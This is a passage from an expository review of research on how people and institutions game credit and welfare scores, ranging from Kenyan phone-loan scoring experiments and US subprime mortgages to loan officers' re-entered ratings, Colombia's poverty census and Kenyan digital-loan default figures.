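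The app also openly invited participants to look like high earners, and nobody lost anything if they succeeded. Some borrowers would be less willing to mislead a real lender, or would fear being blacklisted if they got a larger loan and couldn't repay it.

The choice of targets favors the strategy-robust method. The researchers chose targets partly because the standard and adjusted rules differed enough to be worth comparing, a criterion they hadn't listed in their original plan. They acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are unusually sensitive to gaming. They also made the adjustment strong enough to produce visibly different rules. These choices are sensible for a stress test, but they mean that 11 percent isn't an estimate of what the method would gain on a typical score. A lender with thousands of features might see less damage from gaming, because each feature has little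 weight, or it might be unable to estimate how hard each one is to game.

A power outage and an app flaw made it hard for some people to upload data in the first two weeks of the full rules, and the researchers had to discard a later week after a server failure. Fewer than 1,000 of the 1,557 participants were still active by January. The implemented rules also contained a small error in the distribution of gaming ability and relied on preliminary cost estimates. The researchers calculated that the median rule they used still offered 90 percent of the improvement expected from a corrected one, so these mistakes probably made the method look slightly worse than it is.

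### Whether a lender should keep its rule secret

On the main figures, hiding a rule worked better than adjusting it. The hidden standard rules had an error of $3.78, $0.35 less than that of the strategy-robust rules when those were public. The hidden rules were only slightly less accurate than in the control weeks, when nobody had a reason to game them. A lender that could be sure of keeping its score secret would have little need to measure manipulation costs.

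Uncertainty can also discourage gaming directly. Björkegren and colleagues point out that people who dislike risk will put less effort into changing a feature if they aren't sure how much it counts. Their main model excludes this effect because it assumes people care only about the average payoff, but the effect fits the behavior of a trader who won't spend airtime on a rumor.

A check in the study's appendix makes the advantage of secrecy look less certain. It excludes people who had earlier been paid for a single behavior that also appeared in the rule they later faced, since they had practice. In the remaining sample, standard rules had an error of $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when disclosed. Strategy-robust rules also did worse when hidden, with an error of $4.41 compared with $4.11. The hidden figures are very imprecise, and because each rule counts equally in the average, a few odd results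 in a small group may have moved them a lot. The check doesn't support the claim that disclosure makes rules less accurate, but it does support the adjustment, since strategy-robust rules still had smaller errors than standard ones when the formula was public.

The experiment's conditions were also unusually favorable to secrecy. A participant facing a hidden rule had one week to guess it, and the only feedback was a single payment at the end. The next week usually brought a different challenge, and the researchers deliberately prevented people from using a disclosed formula in a hidden challenge for the same target. Kenyan borrowers can deal with one lender for years and share what they learn with friends, and the fraudster with 30 SIM cards needed less time than that. The $3.78 is best read as the error of a secret rule before people have had time to work it out.

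Björkegren and colleagues also used the costs they had measured in Nairobi to simulate repeated retraining, which usually accompanies secrecy. Here too, the simulated people adapted fully each time. After about four rounds, the ordinary rules came close to the strategy-robust ones, but then they got worse. The decline was small for income, but the rule for intelligence eventually did worse than it had before any retraining.

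A lender can adjust its rule to be strategy-robust and also keep it secret. In the control weeks, the adjustment increased the error by about $0.07. When the formula was public, it reduced the error by $0.51. If a lender's losses rise in proportion to the error, the adjustment is worthwhile when the chance that borrowers will learn the whole formula exceeds about one in eight. A lender that rarely changes its score, or that would take months to notice a leak, has the most to gain from the adjustment.

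Competition may make such a rule hard to sustain. The researchers could keep a low weight on texts because no one else was making rules in their experiment. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik treat lending on credit scores as a case where a competitive market sets the weights, which end up being whatever best fits the current data. If one lender underweights a feature to discourage gaming, a rival can give it full weight and attract the customers who look good on it. Frankel and Kartik raise the possibility of using government policy to make the resulting decisions more accurate, which an individual lender may be unable to do.

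Some reasons to disclose a score have nothing to do with its accuracy. European data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and a borrower who doesn't know why their credit limit fell can't correct a mistake or contest the decision. CDEP's *Manipulation-Proof Prediction* (2023), a project summary from a research center at Columbia University, describes gaming as an obstacle to making algorithms transparent. The experiment gives regulators and lenders a way to measure that obstacle. In Nairobi, a rule designed to be public had 9.3 percent more error among people who had a week to exploit it.

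## How older credit and welfare scores changed once they were used

Participants in the Nairobi experiment had a week to respond to each rule, and nobody was lending them money. For years, older scores have helped decide who gets mortgages, bank loans and welfare benefits. For some of these scores, researchers have records of how people behaved before and after they had a reason to adapt. In several cases, lenders, bank staff and local officials adapted, rather than the people being scored.

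### Mortgages that lenders meant to sell

The clearest measured case of proxy collapse comes from US subprime mortgages, which went mainly to people with recent credit problems. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied these loans during a decade when lenders increasingly sold them to investors, a practice called securitization. In a 2009 version of the paper, they reported that the share of new subprime loans being securitized rose from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006.

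An investor who buys thousands of mortgages sees only what the lender reports, mainly each borrower's FICO score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A loan officer can learn more, for example that an applicant may soon lose their job or that an appraiser has overvalued the house. Finding this out takes time, and investors won't pay extra for information they can't verify. So a lender that expects to sell the loan has very little reason to ask, unlike one that expects to keep it.

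Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and want the same loan. Eighty have a 5 percent chance of defaulting and twenty have a 40 percent chance. One lender keeps its loans, so it interviews everyone and turns down the twenty riskier applicants, and 5 percent of its borrowers default. Another lender sells its loans and approves all 100, and 12 default. A model fitted to the first lender's records will predict a 5 percent default rate for the second lender's borrowers. The score had looked accurate partly because loan officers were turning away people it rated too highly. No applicant has changed a feature, so this isn't gaming in the earlier sense.

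To see whether this happened, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, using the borrower's score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and a few other terms. They then used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted, and the model's predictions were too low by an average of 7.8 percentage points, more than half the actual rate. The gap grew to 14.7 points for loans made in 2005 and 25.5 points for those made in 2006. Refitting the model to all the earlier years reduced these last two errors to 8.3 and 15.1 points, but its predictions were still much too low.

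The model also got worse at predicting which borrowers would default. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 when the predictions are no help, was 7 percent on the loans used to build it, about 3 percent on loans from 2001 and 1 percent on loans from 2006. A general rise in defaults wouldn't by itself have this effect, since a model can predict too few defaults and still rank borrowers correctly.

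Interest rates are the best evidence that lenders did most of the adapting. In 1997, the FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio explained only about 3 percent of the variation in borrowers' rates, which suggests that lenders were also using information that never reached investors. By 2006, the two variables explained almost 50 percent. Rates also became more similar among borrowers with the same low score. Borrowers can't make lenders ignore other information, even if they can raise their own scores. The model's errors were largest for the applicants about whom a careful loan officer would have learned most: people with low scores and small down payments and, from 2003, people who had documented little of their income or assets.

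Borrowers may have adapted too. Loans with little documentation grew from about 25 to 45 percent of the sample, and applicants who see that nobody is checking can easily exaggerate. The data can't distinguish exaggeration by borrowers from carelessness by lenders, but lenders chose how much to check.

Falling house prices can't easily explain the errors on loans from 2004, because the national price index didn't drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. Rajan and colleagues also refitted the model each year and gave it the actual later change in each state's house prices, which no forecaster could have known, and about half of the error remained. They also used the earliest low-documentation loans to predict defaults on those made in 1999 and 2000, before most of the growth in securitization, and the average error was close to zero. However, they had no figures on how much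 each lender sold, so other market changes over the same years could explain part of the remaining half.

### The cutoff at 620

Investors were wary of loans to people with FICO scores below 620, so lenders could sell a loan made to a borrower with a score of 621 more easily than one made to a borrower with 619, although the two borrowers looked almost identical on paper. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, compared loans on either side of the line. Among loans that lenders had sold, those just above 620 defaulted about 10 to 25 percent more often than those just below it, despite the borrowers' slightly higher scores. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had screened applicants less carefully when they expected to sell the loan.

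In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman instead trace the cutoff to underwriting guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy US mortgages. If these guidelines led lenders to screen applicants below the cutoff more carefully, borrowers just above it would default more often than those just below, whether or not lenders sold their loans. The published version of the paper adds that lenders changed their screening at such cutoffs even where the chance of selling the loan stayed the same. According to Bubb and Kaufman's 2011 rejoinder, the other side replied that the pair had wrongly pooled loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that the 620 rule applied only to loans with little documentation.

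The dispute matters a great deal for judging whether securitization caused the wider failure, because the jump at 620 was the closest thing to an experiment on that question. It matters less for anyone who uses a score, because on both accounts lenders relied on the score instead of their own checks, and borrowers just above 620 turned out to be worse risks than those just below it.

### Loan officers who tried again

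A bank can try to prevent careless judgment by letting a computer decide who gets a loan. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) uses records of 242,011 consumer loan applications from May 2008 to June 2010 at a large European bank that did this. Loan officers typed in each applicant's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and rejected anyone whose rating was worse than a cutoff. The officers couldn't overrule the system, but they could change the entries and ask for a new rating.

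The officers had good reason to do this because their bonuses, worth up to a quarter of their salaries, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. The bank's official records kept only the final entries. A separate risk system stored every attempt, but most officers didn't know about it.

In one case from May 2009, a customer with debts of €23,000 applied to borrow €4,000. The rating came back as 12, one notch too poor for approval. The officer raised the monthly income entered in the application from €1,900 to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which changed the rating to 11. The officer then entered debts of €19,000, saw the application fail again, changed the figure back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

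The bank had tightened its cutoff from 14 to 11 that January without changing the officers' sales targets. Applications that first came out at 12 now narrowly failed, and officers made on average 0.83 more attempts on them than before. Officers generally made fewer attempts on applications rated 15 or worse, which were now further from the cutoff.

The default records suggest that these changes were not honest corrections. When the cutoff was 14, 12.15 percent of loans rated exactly 14 after more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09 percent of those given the same rating after one or two attempts. After the cutoff moved to 11, the rates for loans rated exactly 11 were 10.11 and 7.83 percent. At better ratings, where officers had no need to push an application past the cutoff, default rates did not clearly differ by number of attempts. The first rating also predicted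 default, but the improvement between the first and last ratings did not.

The damage was therefore mostly at the cutoff, where the same rating now covered two groups with quite different risks. Across the whole scale, the ratings still carried a lot of information, since about 2.5 percent of all the bank's borrowers defaulted, far fewer than at the cutoff. Even so, the published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), estimates that volume-based incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

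Bonuses of this kind can do harm even where officers have more discretion. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a controlled experiment in which a company moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The officers made 31 percent more loans, and the default rate rose by 28 percent.

### Borrowers who rent a history or stop paying

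US borrowers have also adapted. A credit card holder can name an "authorized user", who may spend on the account but isn't responsible for the debt. Since 1975, federal rules have required lenders to consider these accounts when the authorized user is the holder's spouse, partly because married women had been unable to get credit when their joint accounts appeared only under their husbands' names. Card companies generally reported all authorized users without identifying spouses, so credit score developers couldn't tell spouses from other users.

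In 2007, companies began selling access to this loophole. They arranged for a stranger with an old, well-run account to add the customer as an authorized user, a practice called "piggybacking". The customer received no card and couldn't spend anything, but the account's whole history appeared in the customer's credit file.

In *Credit Where None is Due?*, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) estimated how much adding an old account in good standing could raise a credit score. They added an imaginary 16-year-old account with a perfect record to each of 232,467 credit records from 2003. Scores rose by an average of 6.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and by 22.4 points for people whose own oldest account was less than two years old. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up into the next category. People with recent missed payments gained much less. Among subprime borrowers with two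 or more missed payments in the past two years, only 7.9 percent moved up.

This simulation shows how far the inputs could move, but it doesn't show proxy collapse, because nobody in it bought an account or defaulted on a loan. The records also predate the companies that sold the service. They do show that a lender would lose little accuracy overall by ignoring authorized-user accounts. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their scoring model without these accounts, a standard measure of how well it separated good borrowers from bad fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. The loss was generally larger for people with short or thin credit histories, who have little else in their files. The accounts usually belong to relatives, whose finances give some indication of a person's own. The company behind FICO chose to give the accounts less weight, which is close to the best policy for data that people can manipulate,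 according to the models of strategic response.

A borrower can also change the outcome that lenders record. When US state governments sued the mortgage lender Countrywide, it settled by agreeing to ease loan terms for borrowers who had fallen seriously behind, so missed payments became the test of who needed help. *Mortgage Modification and Strategic Behavior* (Mayer, Morrison and colleagues, 2014) compared the change in missed payments among Countrywide borrowers with the change in a comparison group. Immediately after the settlement was announced, Countrywide's monthly delinquency rate rose by more than 0.54 percentage points, or 10 percent.

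The rise was largest among borrowers who were otherwise least likely to default. In an earlier draft, Mayer and colleagues identified them as people with plenty of unused credit on their cards and small mortgages relative to the value of their homes. Econlib's *Incentives Matter* quotes a passage from the study describing Countrywide customers who fell behind on their first mortgages but stayed current on their other debts, which would be unusual for people who had run out of money.

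A 10 percent rise implies that about one in eleven of the borrowers who were behind had fallen behind because of the offer. Missed payments were therefore still a usable sign of hardship, but a weaker one. A lender that trained its next score on these records might also underestimate how much ample credit and a valuable home mattered, because the defaulters would include people who had them.

### A poverty score in Colombia

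In 1994, Colombia began a "Census of the Poor", which turned answers to about two dozen questions on housing, utilities, education and family into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance and, later, other benefits. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring program, but each municipality ran its own interviews and entered its own data.

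At first, many residents believed that an interview alone would bring benefits, and municipalities held unusually many interviews before local elections. Some time after July 1997, the central government gave local officials the formula. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that far more people then began to score just below the eligibility line of 47 than just above it.

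In records covering about 18 million people, the drop at a score of 47 appeared in 1998 and grew until 2003. To rule out a real increase in poverty, Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 that were not used to decide benefits. Those scores showed no such drop. The formula also doesn't produce more combinations of answers just below 47 than just above it.

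In most places the recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so whoever was cheating had changed the answers from which the program calculated the scores. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same town and month, and 97 percent of them scored below 47. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighborhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. Families did lie, and there were stories of people hiding their belongings or borrowing children, but families couldn't have arranged for so many identical records. The drop at the cutoff was also larger where mayoral elections were close and an extra vote mattered more.

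In a rough calculation in the 2010 version of the paper, Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. These figures make it almost certain that officials corrupted the inputs, but they don't directly measure how much worse the score became at identifying the poor. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that some of the people whom officials moved below the cutoff may have been in real need. If most were not, Colombia's score underwent a severe proxy collapse around the cutoff.

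### An experiment in Indonesia

Indonesia also scores households on their housing and possessions. Every three or four years, the government sends interviewers to about 25 million households and uses the answers to predict who is poor. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) mentions anecdotes that people sometimes hide televisions and motorcycles under a tarp when the interviewers approach. The paper examines whether such a census also changes what people buy, since a family that expects to lose benefits for owning a television might decide not to get one.

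For the 2015 census, the researchers persuaded the government to vary the questionnaire at random among the country's 34 provinces. Some provinces asked about flat-screen televisions and others about the number of rooms in the house. Separately, some asked how many active SIM cards a household had and others what kind of toilet it had. The government never used these answers to select anyone for benefits, but households didn't know that, and most questions in one census reappear in the next.

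About six months later, a national survey unrelated to benefits asked everyone about all four items. Households in provinces where the census had asked about televisions were 15 percent less likely to report owning one. After another year the difference had disappeared. Retailers' figures showed no fall in television sales, and Banerjee and colleagues calculate that at least 96 percent of the apparent decline was a change in what people reported. The questions on SIM cards, rooms and toilets had no detectable effect on reported ownership. Phone companies' records showed no fall in SIM cards either, though that estimate is less precise.

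The experiment is good evidence that the census didn't distort purchases much, but weaker evidence that people answered it honestly. The census asked about televisions in only some provinces, so the researchers couldn't compare how honestly people answered when benefits were at stake. If families hid televisions from a survey that couldn't affect them, they may well have hidden them from the census too.

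### Why Colombia's score bunched

Colombian officials knew the formula and the cutoff, controlled the data, and could win votes by changing it. Indonesian households knew the questions, but not how much a television counted among 34 characteristics and assets, or how close they were to the cutoff. Going without a television would have been a certain loss for an uncertain benefit years later. In Indonesia, the statistics agency collected the answers while other agencies decided who got help, so the people entering the data had less to gain from changing it.

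The two countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered most, so changes within each system are better evidence. In Colombia, many of the same municipalities ran the census before and after 1997, and the drop at 47 appeared only once officials had the formula. But residents were learning at about the same time that they needed a low score as well as an interview, which made low scores more valuable to politicians, so the formula may not explain the whole change. The European loan officers didn't need a formula, because they could change an entry and immediately see whether the application passed. Colombia kept the formula secret in its second census, which began in 2003, but researchers cited by Camacho and Conover still found individuals manipulating it.

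The bank's records also show how much the reward matters. When the cutoff moved, the extra attempts moved with it, although the officers, the formula and the bonuses stayed the same. As in the models with a sharp cutoff, the reward was largest just short of the cutoff.

Verification affected which entries officers could easily change in an application. They needed documents to add income or assets, but could reduce a customer's debts or expenses by leaving some out. Berg and colleagues found that it was the reductions that were associated with higher default rates. Officers also made fewer rating attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account activity that the bank recorded itself. The bank checked documents only for a random sample of loans, and only after paying them out.

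Checking entries for accuracy doesn't help when they are true but misleading. A piggybacker's credit file lists a real account whose owner paid on time for 16 years, but that owner is someone else. Phone lenders have the same difficulty when a treasurer keeps a savings group's money in their own mobile wallet, because the balance is real but doesn't belong to the treasurer.

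## Default and over-indebtedness in lenders' and regulators' records

Rajan and colleagues could observe a mortgage model's failure because they had its predictions and the later defaults for the same loans. For phone loans, the Central Bank of Kenya publishes a cruder measure, the share of lenders' outstanding loans that has gone bad. In its stability report, that share is 83.1 percent for loans below KSh 1,000 and 69.4 percent for loans of KSh 1,000 to 5,000. The lowest share is 16.4 percent, for loans of KSh 50,001 to 100,000.

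Lenders usually count a loan as non-performing once it is more than 90 days overdue. The share of outstanding loans that are non-performing isn't the chance that a borrower defaults, and for short loans the two can differ widely. Sacco Review's *Majority of Kenyans borrowing Ksh 1,000 or less default on loans* treats them as the same when it concludes, from figures it dates to June 2025, that eight in ten people who borrowed the smallest amounts failed to repay. If that were right, phone scores would be close to useless for small loans. The figures also cover only the licensed digital credit providers, not the banks' phone loans.

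### How a low default rate can produce a high share of bad loans

The share of bad loans on a lender's books can be much higher than the share of loans that borrowers fail to repay, because repaid loans leave the books while unpaid ones stay until the lender writes them off. Suppose a lender makes 100 one-month loans of the same size every month, borrowers never repay 10 of them, and the lender keeps each unpaid loan on its books for a year after the due date. It then has 100 loans that aren't yet due and 120 that are overdue, of which 90 are more than three months late. If the lender counts those 90 as bad, its share of bad loans is 90 out of 220, or 41 percent, although borrowers fail to repay only 10 percent of the loans it makes.

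If borrowers fail to repay a fraction *p* of the loans, and the lender keeps unpaid loans for *N* months after the due date, the share of bad loans is

*p*(*N* − 3) / (1 + *pN*).

| Loans that borrowers never repay | Bad share if kept 1 year | Kept 2 years | Kept 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 48% | 59% |
| 10% | 41% | 62% | 72% |
| 20% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| 30% | 59% | 77% | 84% |

A bad share of 83.1 percent fits a default rate of 27 percent if lenders keep unpaid loans for three years, and 79 percent if they keep them for two. It is impossible to say which is closer without knowing when lenders write loans off.

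CGAP analyzed records of more than 20 million digital loans in Tanzania and reported in 2018 that borrowers had defaulted on 17 percent of the loans granted. At the end of the period studied, 85 percent of the loans still open were more than 90 days late. A default rate of 17 percent is high, but the 85 percent figure alone would make the lending look far worse than it was, because it leaves out loans already repaid.

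Growth, by contrast, lowers the share of bad loans, because new loans haven't had time to go bad. If lending doubles every year, a 27 percent default rate with unpaid loans kept on the books for three years gives a bad share of 65 percent instead of 83. Kenya's digital credit providers have been growing at about that pace. If lending below KSh 1,000 had doubled every year, no default rate could produce a share of 83.1 percent in this model, however long lenders kept the unpaid loans. So the smallest loans probably include much old debt, from lenders that have since moved to larger loans or that already had old loans on their books when they got a license. Some may also be the unpaid remainders of larger loans, if the central bank sorts loans by the amount still owed.

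The Central Bank of Kenya puts digital credit providers' overall share of bad loans at 16.02 percent in December 2024 and 15.9 percent in March 2025. Both figures are below the lowest share for any size of loan. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the breakdown by size must come from a different date or a different calculation. If the overall figure and the breakdown both measure money owed, and the June 2025 total was 18 percent, for example, then loans of up to KSh 5,000 made up at most 3 percent of the money owed, so these small loans can go bad very often without costing lenders much.

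The central bank also infers that digital lenders vet borrowers better than commercial banks, whose share of bad loans was 17.1 percent in December 2024. That doesn't follow, because the banks make longer loans and were hardly growing. The banks' share has since fallen to 14.8 percent, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Commercial Banks' Credit Officer Survey for Quarter Ended June 30, 2026*, but the drop doesn't show that they now vet borrowers better than digital lenders.

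### Why the smallest loans go bad

Even after these corrections, borrowers almost certainly default more often on small loans than on large ones. One possible reason is that, since April 2020, Kenyan lenders have not been allowed to report defaults of KSh 1,000 or less to credit reference bureaus. A borrower who knows this can default on a KSh 800 loan without being blacklisted, though the lender will probably refuse to lend to them again.

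A lender can report someone who owes KSh 3,000, so the high bad share just above this reporting floor is evidence against the floor as the main explanation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because when the bad share is already high, large differences in default rates change it only slightly. If unpaid loans are kept for three years, bad shares of 83.1 and 69.4 percent would correspond to default rates of 27 and 9 percent. The floor could therefore still have a real effect.

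Records from before the floor existed provide better evidence. In the bureau records for 2016 to 2018 that MicroSave analyzed, about half of the digital borrowers with bad loans owed less than $10, or roughly KSh 1,000. Lenders could and did report all of those people. Small defaults were therefore already common before the floor, though the floor may have made them more common.

A simpler explanation is that lenders give small loans to the people they know least about or trust least. Suppose 1,000 new customers each get KSh 500. If 300 never repay and the other 700 repay each loan 97 percent of the time, about 32 percent of the first loans go bad. The lender then offers larger loans to the 679 people who repaid, and 3 percent of those go bad. Default falls steeply with loan size even though nobody has gamed anything and the lender has acted sensibly.

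The lender may be content with this. The 321 bad loans cost it KSh 160,500, or KSh 236 for each good customer it found. At the rates researchers estimated for Tala and Branch in 2021, a single thirty-day loan of KSh 5,000 earns about KSh 740. A lender charging those rates can afford a high loss rate on first loans, and may even lose money by being too careful and turning away customers who would have repaid for years.

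Some of the 300 may be stolen identities used by an organized fraudster, who collects many first loans and repays none. Others may be honest people who ran out of money, or who spent the loan and then found that the penalty for not repaying was small.

Any defaults caused by gaming should appear mainly among larger loans, because borrowers who succeed in raising their scores get larger loans. The smallest loans go mostly to people who haven't yet tried to raise their scores, or who tried and failed. A high share of bad loans among the smallest is therefore poor evidence of gaming, and the steep fall in that share as loans get larger is roughly what a lender would see if its scores and limits were still sorting people correctly.

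### How many borrowers are in trouble

Default records track loans, so they don't directly show whether a person is over-indebted, meaning unable to service their debts without repeated hardship or further borrowing. Official totals are also a poor guide to the number of borrowers. Capital FM, citing central bank data, reported that active loan accounts at digital credit providers rose by 71 percent in 2025 to 6.74 million, but someone with loans from four lenders may hold four of those accounts. Business Daily reported that Kenyans increasingly use these loans for food and school fees. That suggests hardship, although borrowing for school fees can also be ordinary budgeting when fees are due before payday.

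Surveys come closer, but each measures something different. The largest on digital borrowers is the phone survey that FSD Kenya and CGAP ran from January to March 2017. *New Consumer Protection and Competition Policies Are Needed*, by Blackmon, Mazer and colleagues, describes a later survey of 793 users of digital financial services. They also analyzed records from bank and non-bank lenders for a joint study by Kenya's competition authority and the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action, and summarized that study in December 2021.

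| Measure | Who and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had ever repaid a digital loan late | Digital borrowers, early 2017 | About half |
| Said they had ever defaulted | Digital borrowers, early 2017 | 12% |
| Had cut food purchases to repay a loan | Digital borrowers, early 2017 | 20% |
| Had borrowed more to repay an existing loan | Digital borrowers, early 2017 | 16% |
| Had several digital loans at once | Digital credit users, before mid-March 2020 | 33% |
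| Had at least one loan over 90 days late | Digital borrowers in bureau records, 2016–2018 | 38% |

None of these measures over-indebtedness exactly. A person who once skipped a few meals to pay a lender counts the same as one who does it every month, and a shopkeeper with two loans may be able to repay both. Gubbins and Totolo use a broader measure of vulnerability in the 2017 survey, based on five statements. Respondents said whether they often had trouble making money last, had sold assets or borrowed to repay a loan in the past year, had gone without enough food, had gone without medicine, and would be unable to raise about a month's income within three days. Those who reported three or more count as severely vulnerable. But somebody with no debts can meet that test, so it mostly measures poverty.

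The 2017 survey probably missed some of the people in the most trouble. Interviewers called respondents on the numbers they had given in 2016 and failed to reach 31 percent of them. That group would include any borrower who had changed SIM cards to escape a debt.

In CGAP's survey in Tanzania, 31 percent of digital borrowers said they had defaulted, far more than in Kenya, but only 9 percent had cut food purchases to repay and 4 percent had borrowed more. The two countries differ in many ways, and people may admit to default more readily in one than in the other. Still, the comparison is consistent with the idea that some Kenyans repaid by going without things they needed, and their lenders would have recorded those repayments as good behavior.

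### How a growing debt can look like a good record

A trader who uses each new loan to repay the last can have a perfect repayment record until the borrowing stops. Suppose she borrows KSh 5,000 from lender A at 15 percent a month, about what the apps charged in 2021. She can't repay from her income, so a month later she borrows enough from lender B to pay A in full. The month after that, she borrows from A to repay B.

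| Month | Lender | New loan (KSh) | Owed a month later (KSh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5,000 | 5,750 |
| 2 | B | 5,750 | 6,613 |
| 3 | A | 6,613 | 7,604 |
| 4 | B | 7,604 | 8,745 |
| 5 | A | 8,745 | 10,057 |
| 6 | B | 10,057 | 11,565 |

Her debt has more than doubled in six months. Lender A has made her three loans, all repaid on time, so it has good reason to keep raising her limit. If A won't lend her KSh 11,565 in the seventh month, she will default on her loan from B. The two lenders' records will then show five repaid loans and one default, although she could never afford any of the six.

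Lender A's score correctly predicts that a borrower will repay A, but she can do so only because lender B lends her the money. A trader who pays half of each debt from her own income and borrows the rest will go longer before defaulting, which makes her look even safer.

The arrangement also depends on the supply of credit. People can keep refinancing as long as lenders raise limits and new lenders arrive, and a score trained on data from those years will rate them as reliable. If several lenders tighten lending at once, many of these borrowers will default together, for a reason that does not appear in their phone records. Kenyan lenders have increased their total lending so quickly that this has hardly had a chance to happen on a large scale.

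Blackmon and colleagues found that people who borrowed from several lenders were more likely to default than people who took several loans from one. Borrowing from several lenders could lead to default, or people already in trouble may look for more lenders. In the survey, 52 percent of people asked why they had several loans at once mentioned emergencies, and 35 percent mentioned low loan limits.

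In the lenders' records, 96 percent of people with loans from several providers had usually taken them within 30 days of each other. Borrowers could show this pattern without using one loan to repay another. Two thirty-day loans can overlap only if the borrower takes the second within 30 days of the first, and anyone who borrows often from two lenders will have loans close together. To tell whether borrowers were repaying one loan with another, a researcher would need to see money arrive from one lender and go out to another.

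### What credit bureaus miss

A credit bureau could in principle reveal the trader's problem, because it receives records from both lenders. At the time of Blackmon and colleagues' study, Kenyan banks reported once a month, which the researchers considered too slow to catch people borrowing from several lenders. The trader's debt moves from one lender to the other every month, so a monthly file may show a loan she has already repaid and omit the one she has just taken. Files that contain mostly negative information are even less help, because she hasn't missed a payment.

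Non-bank lenders reported nothing to the credit bureaus. In April 2020, the Central Bank of Kenya barred unregulated digital lenders from reporting after complaints that they were misusing the system, and the ban was still in force when Blackmon and colleagues wrote. They proposed daily reporting that would also include mobile-money records and overdrafts. According to the central bank, licensed providers now use the threat of a bad bureau record to deter borrowers from defaulting, but lenders still waiting for a license presumably can't.

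Daily reporting would let lenders judge what a borrower can afford. A lender that sees KSh 6,000 owed elsewhere can take it into account, whereas one that checks only income will treat the trader as free of debt. The change would also hurt some borrowers at first, because lenders that could now see their other debts would refuse them the loans they had relied on to get by.

The reporting floor leaves a smaller gap, since someone who defaults on KSh 900 with each of ten lenders owes KSh 9,000 and may still have a clean file. The case for the floor is that a bureau listing was a heavy punishment for a trivial debt, because it could shut a person out of other credit long after they had spent the loan. Gubbins and Totolo cite a MicroSave estimate that lenders had reported over 2.7 million Kenyans to a bureau for late payment or default.

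Amnesties have changed the records too. When the central bank introduced the floor in 2020, it had the bureaus remove people listed for less than KSh 1,000. In November 2022 it announced a larger scheme for bad phone loans from banks. The banks would forgive at least half of what a borrower owed on loans of up to 30 days, and change the borrower's record from non-performing to performing while the borrower repaid the rest. The central bank expected this to help more than four million people.

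The scheme removed a serious obstacle for those borrowers, but it also changed the outcome data a lender would use to train a score. A model fitted to the repaired records would associate certain habits with good repayment, when the people with those habits had in fact defaulted and a bank had forgiven half the debt. A lender that relies heavily on bureau data, like the large Nairobi bank, would be especially exposed to this error. Borrowers may also have come to expect another amnesty, which would weaken the threat of a listing. Both effects would make a score less accurate, even if nobody manipulated a feature.

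### The Hustler Fund

The government started the Hustler Fund in the same month as the second amnesty, partly for people whom other lenders had turned away. Capital FM Kenya's *Hustler Fund disbursements hit Sh90bn as repeat borrowing, savings rise* (2026) quotes the responsible minister, Wycliffe Oparanya, as saying that the fund had lent KSh 90 billion to 28 million borrowers by July 2026. That many borrowers would be about half the country's population, children included. The average is roughly KSh 3,200 per borrower over more than three and a half years, which means many borrowers must have taken only a few very small loans.

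By the time of the announcement, the fund's lending had slowed to about KSh 50 million a day, compared with an average of about KSh 67 million since the launch. Repeat borrowing would also be expected to rise as a fund of this kind ages, even if many people never repaid, because defaulters can't easily borrow again and later loans go increasingly to people who have borrowed before.

None of these figures measures how likely a borrower is to repay, and total lending is an especially poor proxy. A person who borrows and repays KSh 500 twenty times adds KSh 10,000 to the total, although the fund never risked more than KSh 500 on them at once.

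KCB now uses the fund's records in its own scoring, and they may be useful for scoring people with no other history. But a first loan of KSh 500 is below the reporting floor and takes little money to repay. Once borrowers learn that a good record with the fund can bring a larger limit from KCB, some will take and repay small loans only to raise that limit, and KCB's scoring will then include a feature that is easy to manipulate.

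### Whether phone scores have stopped working

Proxy collapse means that a score's link with repayment has weakened markedly since lenders began to use it. A breakdown of bad loans by size on a single date can't show change over time. The bad-loan shares for all digital loans, 16.02 and then 15.9 percent, are only three months apart, and rapid growth could be hiding a rise in defaults among longer-standing customers.

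The longer series for banks is also inconclusive. Gubbins and Totolo report that bad loans rose from 4.35 percent of bank lending in December 2011 to 9.34 percent in December 2016, as phone lending grew rapidly. But between 2014 and 2016 the share rose at all ten of the largest banks, including those that did little lending by phone, and digital loans were too small a part of total lending to explain much of the increase. They had a much larger effect on the number of people listed as defaulters.

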